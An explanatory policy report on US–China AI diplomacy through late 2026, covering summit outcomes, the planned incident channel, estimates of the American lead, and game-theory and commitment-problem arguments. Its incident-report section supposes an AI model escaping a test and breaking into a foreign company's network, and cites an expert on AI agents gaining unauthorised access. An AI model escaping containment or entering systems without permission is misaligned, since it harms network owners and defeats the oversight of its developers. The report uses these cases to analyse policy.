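# Why US–China talks on artificial intelligence have produced few binding commitments

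## What the two governments have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) through official channels since late 2023. Officials have raised the misuse of powerful models by non-state groups, the testing of models before release, and human control over military decisions. The two countries are also rivals in AI, and the United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips. The US Commerce Department tightened these controls on 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

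In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal discussions on AI, and six months later their delegations met in Geneva. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), called the outcomes modest. In May 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two more summits followed that year. The governments now have a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, but they have published no limits on AI that either could verify the other is following.

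### Five steps from a shared statement to a verified limit

A substantive agreement obliges a government to do, disclose or refrain from something specific. Many summit announcements fall short of that to varying degrees, so it helps to rank them by how close they come.

1. Shared statement: both governments express the same view or principle. Neither has to change anything it does.
2. Regular dialogue: officials undertake to keep meeting on the subject. They owe each other attendance.
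3. Notification of incidents: each government undertakes to tell the other when a certain kind of event happens, for instance when one of its models gets into computers abroad without permission.
4. Reciprocal restraint: each government gives up or caps something specific on condition that the other does the same.
5. Verified limit: each government also has an agreed means, such as inspection or technical monitoring, of checking that the other is keeping to the restraint.

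An agreement is substantive only if it at least commits the two governments to notify each other of specified events. If each government decides for itself what a "serious incident" is, neither can show that the other has failed to report one. An unwritten promise, or one that only one side reports, is less substantive than its content suggests, because the other government can later deny it or interpret it differently.

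The scale measures obligation, not usefulness. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices rather than become an arms-control-style negotiation. For them, a well-run series of meetings would be a success in itself. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly said the September summit brought no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

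### Who talks, and who reports what they said

Official talks, which diplomats also call Track I, take place between people who represent their governments. The Geneva meeting was one example. Another was the AI session that the two trade teams held in the United States in September 2026, a few days before the Washington summit. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). CNA reported Bessent's assessment in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Both descriptions were positive, but neither included what either side had conceded.

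Track II talks bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, who speak for themselves. The Center for International Security and Strategy, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regards them as a supplement to official talks that keeps communication going and builds expert consensus for officials to draw on. Track II talks can get into detail. In the center's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, the organisers report that experts from both countries worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, compared what they meant by "loss of control", and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

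Papers from such meetings can have names that mislead newcomers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), a non-governmental American body, published a "consensus agreement" from an October 2025 dialogue, but it binds no government. In it, both delegations recognised that AI poses systemic risks no country can address alone. Track 1.5 dialogues are a middle form that mixes officials with outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that a round in Beijing in August 2026 brought Chinese government agencies and think tanks together with American participants, including the Asia Society.

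After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, or readout, and the two can differ considerably. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the readouts of the May 2026 summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The White House titled its readout *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

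The two governments' accounts of the September summit in Washington are much closer on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the same items as an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's wording on AI beside that of China's State Council.

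The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines that surpass humans. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted China's Foreign Ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two governments' statements therefore differ on whether they agreed to the term, but they match almost line for line on the dialogue and the channel, which is good evidence that both sides accepted those two measures.

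Reports of the Shenzhen summit of 19 November also show no written agreement on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and should keep AI under human control. The joint decision it records is an action plan for the relationship as a whole. A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain, when they would be adopted or how they would be applied, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included it.

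The planned incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a modest step such as a notification or a hotline that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some observers have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that would draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such forums if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical value in attending. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", though the Chinese text does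 not link it to AI.

### The record since November 2023

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that each side issued a readout and that both called the talks "constructive". *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the meeting as one for "setting up the table", with no substantive agreement. Its earlier post, *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, reached the same judgement from the Chinese readout alone.

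In August 2024, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met the US National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. But the last official AI dialogue was still the one held in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written at the start of September 2026. Between those dates, the two countries' presidents reached one understanding, on AI and nuclear weapons, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, according to a Politico report cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

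The table covers only bilateral outputs, so it omits texts that both countries signed with others, such as the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* treats those principles as a sign of some common ground before the September talks.

| Date | Output | What it obliges either side to do | Place on the scale | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
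| November 2023 | Decision to open formal talks on AI | Hold a first meeting | Dialogue (step 2), one meeting only | Sandia National Laboratories |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva meeting, two separate readouts | Nothing specific | Dialogue (step 2), not yet regular | Geopolitechs |
| 27–28 August 2024 | Chinese press release pointing to a second AI round | Meet again, on China's account | Dialogue (step 2), not carried out | Geopolitechs |
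| November 2024 | Lima understanding on AI and nuclear weapons | Hold to a common position | Shared statement (step 1) | MIRI |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit: decision to hold an intergovernmental dialogue | Hold talks | Dialogue (step 2) | Xinhua |
| September 2026, before the summit | First AI session, alongside the trade talks | Meet again before the end of the year; set up an incident channel | Dialogue (step 2) | UDN |
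| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit: AI dialogue and incident channel | Meet again in November; set up the channel | Dialogue (step 2), with an unspecified start on notification (step 3) | Xinhua; ChinaTechNews.com |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit: remarks on human control, an unwritten understanding on military decisions, a promise of "joint guardrails" | Nothing in writing | Shared statement (step 1) at most | Xinhua; VOA; KJZZ |
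| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the next session of the AI dialogue | Attend | Dialogue (step 2) | UDN |

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Two entries would rank higher on a generous reading. The first, the incident channel, looks like a commitment to notify. Bessent described it in a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), as a direct line for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But when the governments announced the channel, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the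 public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under the published terms, a government that discovered one of its own country's models inside a foreign network could keep quiet without breaking any promise. The line may still prove valuable in a crisis, since officials can choose to use it even though nothing obliges them to.

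The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two governments have come to reciprocal restraint. Bessent told CNBC, according to The Straits Times, that they had ruled out starting any "major military operation" unless a human was "involved". If both governments had formally committed to that, each would have given something up. But neither has published such a text, and Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Bessent also defined neither "major" nor "involved", and an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised a similar concern to VOA: without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. Officials may have agreed on more in private, but nobody outside the two governments can tell what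 they promised, so it would be odd to credit them with a specified restraint.

The "joint guardrails" might one day reach the fourth or even the fifth step. For now, they are an announcement about a future negotiation. Before the September summit, the president who made the announcement had wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", in words quoted by AFP.

### The competing explanations

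Observers disagree about why the two governments have not accepted binding limits on AI. Each may fear that any limit would set it back more than its rival. Distrust alone could prevent a deal if each side assumes that the other would sign and then cheat. Inspections close enough to prove compliance could also expose secrets. The negotiators may mean different things by "AI safety" and so agree on less than they appear to. Different negotiating habits could stall even willing governments, and MacCarthy and Schonander attribute part of the trouble at Geneva to who sat in the delegations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* emphasizes divided authority, arguing that neither government has an institution that combines technical testing capacity and national-security authority with access to the top leadership. The absence of China's armed forces from the talks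 would mean that any military promise was made without the people who must carry it out. Hostility to China in the US Congress could make a concession too politically damaging for any president. Or perhaps neither leader has wanted a binding limit enough to push for one.

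## Why each side fears that limits would weaken its position

One explanation for the lack of binding limits is that neither government wants them. Even if the two delegations understood each other perfectly, they could still fail to agree, because each believes a limit would weaken its position relative to the other. International relations scholars call this a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival rather than how much it gains overall. A treaty that made both countries safer could still look like a loss to Washington if it also let China catch up.

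The United States worries that limits would shrink its lead in AI, while China worries that an agreement would keep it behind.

### The American fear of losing a lead

In June 2026 Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, the September remark rules out any bargain in which the United States accepts a real chance of falling behind in return for more safety. But he made it at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news outlet, and may have tailored it to that audience.

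After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent told CNBC that the country's best protection against foreign AI was for American labs to keep their "substantial lead", and he called the labs "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*. If he is right, slowing the labs would make Americans less safe. The argument has some force for cyberattacks, since a defender with the better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker one exploits them. It is much weaker for accidents, because if an American lab loses control of its own system, a longer lead means that system is more capable.

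Donald Trump has rejected limits in broader terms. On 14 September he called demands that his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). When he and Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)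 also quotes him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. A day later he promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. That promise is consistent with his APEC remarks only if he means a bilateral arrangement that does not slow development.

Some Americans who do want to slow down accept the same premise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in a September 2026 essay for the industry to pace itself. He wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from US policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She argues that the obstacle is largely psychological, because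 people treat China's ambitions as achievements and its resources as finished capabilities, so good news about the actual gap never reassures them. If she is right, a bigger lead would not make Washington readier to accept a limit, although supporters of stricter export controls often promise that it would.

### China's fear of being held in second place

Amodei's essay also urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China, act against smugglers and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing answered within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing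 China.

Beijing rejected a package that combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind. The two are hard to separate in its reply, but neither statement, as KPBS reports them, includes a refusal to slow down on equal terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summed up the Chinese view to KPBS by asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States seeks it while restricting China's access to computing power.

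Which country a limit would weaken depends on the kind of limit. If the two governments banned models above a fixed level of capability, American labs would reach the ceiling first and have to stop while Chinese labs caught up, so the United States would lose its lead. If both sides instead agreed to slow development by the same proportion, China would be agreeing to remain second. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, the files that anyone can download to run them, would mainly affect Chinese labs, which rely on open release far more than the leading American labs do. There may be no limit that would weaken both countries equally, so each proposal gives one of them a reason to suspect the other's motives.

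Xi has favoured international rules in his speeches. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The speech was titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety on the same day that Trump rejected global rules. EconoTimes contrasted the two positions in its headline, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

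This is weaker evidence than it looks that Beijing would accept a cap on its own labs. A country in second place has good reason to favour rules about sharing and access, which would constrain the leader more. The concern about danger may also be sincere, but it could justify catching up as easily as restraint. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that models from American companies could find software flaws at scale and posed "serious risks" to China's critical infrastructure. An official who believes that might want a treaty, or he might want equally strong Chinese models for defence, which is the argument Bessent makes for the American side.

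### How large the American lead is

One way analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American models is to take a Chinese model, find the first American model that performed about as well, and count the months between their release dates. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with an index combining many tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar kind of estimate for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, made by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills.

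The other way is to compare the best scores on one test at one moment. Bloomberg Intelligence did this with LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, in a report covered by The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* used the index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and also cited a newer Epoch estimate.

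| What the analysts compared | Period | American lead | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models against the US frontier, overall index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against the US frontier, overall | Tested April 2026 | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Two Chinese open-weight models against closed models, cyber tasks only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
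| Best LiveBench scores | October 2026 | About 3 per cent | The Business Times |
| GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch |
| Best scores on the Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 65 points against 47 | Tom's Hardware |

Estimates of a 3 per cent gap and a seven-month gap between Chinese and American models can both be accurate. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. When strong models all score well on a test, small differences in their scores are little evidence of how they compare on harder work. A larger gap appeared when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a second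 test, models had to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The same results give China some reason for confidence. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. It also beat GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. AISI had measured a wider gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. However, it warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether Chinese labs would match the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. Its comparison also does not apply outside hacking.

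Each government can cite an estimate that suits it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the figure of about 3 per cent as the lowest on record. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap was instead widening, perhaps to nine months, as Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies make it harder for others to train models on their outputs.

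The United States has a real but short lead, according to the estimates in months, which are the better guide to difficult tasks. A short lead may be the worst kind for negotiation. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A lead of about seven months is also too short for American officials to feel they can give up any of it. If the gap were five years, China might prefer a freeze to a race it had no hope of winning, and Washington could pause for a year without much risk.

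### What an incident report gives away

Governments can fear disclosure even when nobody is asking them to slow AI development. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese company's network. To give Beijing a useful warning, Washington would have to identify the network, describe what the model did there and say when the lab noticed. Chinese officials could use that information to work out what the model can do without human help and where the lab's containment failed. If Beijing replied with details of how the model got in, it would reveal to Washington which Chinese defences had failed.

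Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the two governments would likely use the planned incident channel if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. He also said that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, but a company has an incentive to keep its report short if it expects a rival government to see it.

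The fear that incident reports would reveal a model's abilities is better founded for closed models than for open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and the British and American institutes have already published how many steps of an attack Kimi K3 completes. An incident report about such a model would add little. American labs keep their strongest systems closed, so Beijing could learn a great deal from a report about an unreleased one. The two governments could reduce the problem by sending only a notice that an incident is under way, the network involved and a number to call. This might prevent a mistaken retaliation, and it would expose far less than the inspections a binding limit might need, but it would not help the other side fix the vulnerability.

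### A worked example of the race

A simple two-player game shows why each government might race to develop AI even if it would prefer that both held back. Each side chooses to limit its development or to race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American payoff first.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
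| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China accepts limits, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by accepting limits too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by accepting limits. Racing is better in both cases, and because the game is symmetrical, the same holds for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both accepted limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better communication does not solve it, because even a government certain that the other would accept limits would still race.

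The main reply to the relative-gains argument is that racing is dangerous for everyone, including the winner. An AI system that shuts down hospitals or sets off a military crisis could hurt both countries, whichever one built it. In the game, suppose the first country to race creates an accident risk that lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5, and a second racer lowers them by a further 0.5. A country that races alone now gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the other gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If both race, each gets 2 − 2 = 0.

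| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **United States races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each side's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If China accepts limits, the United States does better by accepting them too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5 for racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, with a payoff of 0 instead of −0.5 for accepting limits.

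Let *p* be the chance that China limits. Limiting gives the United States an expected payoff of 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 3.5*p* − 0.5, and racing gives it 2.5*p*. Limiting is better when *p* is above one half, so each country does better to limit if it thinks the other is more likely than not to limit too. If both think this is less likely than not, they race and each gets a payoff of zero, even though neither wants to exploit the other.

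Accident risk alone therefore does not produce an agreement. Each country's choice depends on how much danger its own decision to race adds, not on the total danger. In this example, once China is racing, American restraint removes only 0.5 of danger and gives up 1 in position. If the second racer added more than 1 in danger, each country would do better to accept limits regardless of what the other did. If the first racer added less than 1, the prisoner's dilemma would return.

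Bessent's "shield" bears on that last condition. An official who believes that American labs make the country safer by staying ahead puts the harm from American racing well below 1, perhaps below zero. He can accept that AI is dangerous and still conclude that the United States should race. Two governments that agree on the risks in general terms may therefore believe they are playing different games.

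Concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder still. In the second table both countries lose the same amount from an accident, so a lone racer still finishes 3 points ahead. A government that cared only about its relative position would therefore ignore the danger, but most governments presumably care about both. If each government values a one-point lead over its rival at an extra tenth of a point, racing alone is worth 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 and limiting alone is worth −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. The chance that the other side limits must then reach 80 per cent, up from 50, before limiting is the better choice. If each point of lead is worth more than an extra sixth of a point, racing is better even when the other side is certain to limit.

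The game's symmetric payoffs also overstate the prospects for a deal, because a real limit might suit one side better. If an agreement held China in second place and so lowered its payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2, China would prefer to race alone for 2.5. The United States would foresee this and race as well. To prevent this, someone would have to offer China compensation worth at least half a point. Access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate, but Amodei asked Washington to refuse it, although he wants a slowdown.

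The game has only one round and two choices. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for breaking a promise, which makes restraint easier to sustain. They can also limit some activities and continue others. The game treats each country as one decision-maker, although companies build most of the systems. In the game, both sides also know the payoffs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the accident risk.

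### Whether shared danger has changed what the governments do

Some evidence suggests that both governments take the danger seriously. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. Xi has called for coordination for the same reasons. The incident channel would make little sense if either government thought only the other's citizens could get hurt.

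But the measures the two governments have accepted require neither side to give up any capability. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, though he expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system. Such conversations could bring the two governments' estimates of the accident risk closer together and make racing safer, for instance if the two sides share methods for testing models before release. Safer racing would benefit everyone, but it would also weaken the case for a limit, because a government that thinks it can race safely has less reason to stop.

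The fear of losing ground explains well why the two countries have not agreed to cap AI development. It also fits the understanding on AI and nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which did not weaken either side's position in the AI race. It explains less well why the incident channel is vague. The governments announced the channel without publishing a definition of a serious incident, even though agreeing on one would not slow any lab and a short notice would reveal little.

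## Why neither side expects the other to keep its word

Even if both governments wanted to limit AI, each might refuse because it expected the other to sign and then cheat. Each can cite promises it believes the other has broken. Washington mainly cites a 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, while Beijing cites a growing list of American restrictions on chips, some introduced just before or after talks meant to improve relations.

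### How a promise can lose its value

States sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traces some of these wars to commitment problems. Both sides would prefer a certain bargain to a fight, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, and no higher authority can enforce it. The other side expects the bargain to be broken, so it refuses.

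He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. The threat of later retaliation does not help, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back cannot retaliate.

In Fearon's model each side understands the other's motives perfectly, so the distrust comes from the situation. Reassurance does not remove this distrust, though it could overcome the distrust in the accident game.

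A bargain is especially fragile when the thing on offer is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Advanced chips, the obvious compensation for Chinese restraint, raise the same difficulty. Chinese companies could use them to train stronger models, and Beijing could then ask for better terms. Beijing, for its part, worries that it might freeze its models in return for chips and find a year later that Washington had stopped the deliveries. But Fearon notes that such bargains fail only when even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. Suppliers can deliver chips in batches, so a chip deal has a better chance than a deal over an island.

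Powell (2006), who developed Fearon's work, warned that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if scholars use it wherever states cannot bind themselves. For AI, then, one has to identify what would later make breaking a promise worthwhile. As a rough rule, a government does better to keep a promise while *G* is less than *q* × *C*, where *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise, *q* is the chance that the other side finds out, and *C* is what it then loses, for instance through sanctions. With invented numbers, if *q* is one half and *C* is 8, keeping the promise is better as long as cheating gains less than 4. Suppose cheating gains only 2 today, but a new way of training models will raise that to 6 next year. Both sides can then see at the signing that the promise will hold for only about a year.

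The gunslingers are the extreme case, in which *C* falls to zero because the victim can no longer impose a penalty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI that far surpasses humans. It concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building such AI. This conclusion depends on a lead in AI becoming decisive and permanent. A lead of about seven months is not decisive or permanent, but officials who expect it to become so would already have reason to refuse a limit.

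### Washington's case: the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give their companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and set up a hotline. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) use the same wording, so neither side can dispute what it promised. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Barack Obama called the agreement a "common understanding" and, in the same announcement, threatened sanctions on Chinese hackers who continued.

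This promise was reciprocal restraint, the fourth of five steps on the scale of commitments used for AI, and higher than anything the two governments have put in writing on AI. But it did not cover ordinary spying between governments, and whether a theft broke the promise depended on the thief's intent, which outsiders can rarely establish. It also gave neither side a right to inspect anything.

According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), the American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 per cent in two years, and private security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its pledge. FireEye had counted 262 break-ins, 182 of them on American networks, by 72 suspected Chinese groups. Thirteen groups were still active after September 2015. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks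 Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) concluded from the same data that the understanding had made only a small difference.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the decline in Chinese hacking to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their understanding. Domain-b's *Chinese hacking activity drops after public scrutiny, US pressure* (2016) reported that the company suspected several causes, including Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hacking, and American action. In 2014 the US Justice Department had indicted five hackers from a unit of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* says some in the Obama administration took the decline as proof that their approach had worked. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) that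 the FireEye report did not prove the deal was working.

The timing suggests that the diplomacy still mattered. According to SecurityWeek, FireEye saw an even steeper drop in activity before the two presidents met, and activity then stayed low. Beijing may have restrained its hackers to avoid sanctions just before the visit, in which case the negotiation had much of its effect before anyone announced a result. The remaining attacks also seemed more focused and calculated. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so better concealment may account for part of the drop.

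In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", but also that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* adds that he had seen China's behaviour erode over the previous year, which puts the deterioration about two years after the promise. The Justice Department had charged a state-owned Chinese company earlier that month. Both the charge and Joyce's statement are accusations by the injured party. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Beijing may never have meant to stop and only wanted to avoid getting caught, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can confirm that.

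The episode fits the rough rule better than a theory about Chinese character. Hacking fell while Washington was threatening specific penalties, and American officials say it later rose again. Sceptics in Congress and the White House can fairly conclude that an unenforceable Chinese promise will not last. Yet a couple of years of partial compliance is worth more in AI than in most fields, because the leading models change within months.

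### Smuggled chips and copied models

American suspicions about AI itself begin with chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Bessent said that several federal agencies wanted to put the company on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell said that the Commerce Department had received a classified warning about the company in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. The case against Megaspeed remains unproven. Donald Trump has ordered action against suspected chip transfers three times in 2026 (Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*).

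Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The earlier American controls covered shipments of chips and servers but largely not remote use, so a Chinese lab that trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia was using a gap in the rules rather than smuggling.

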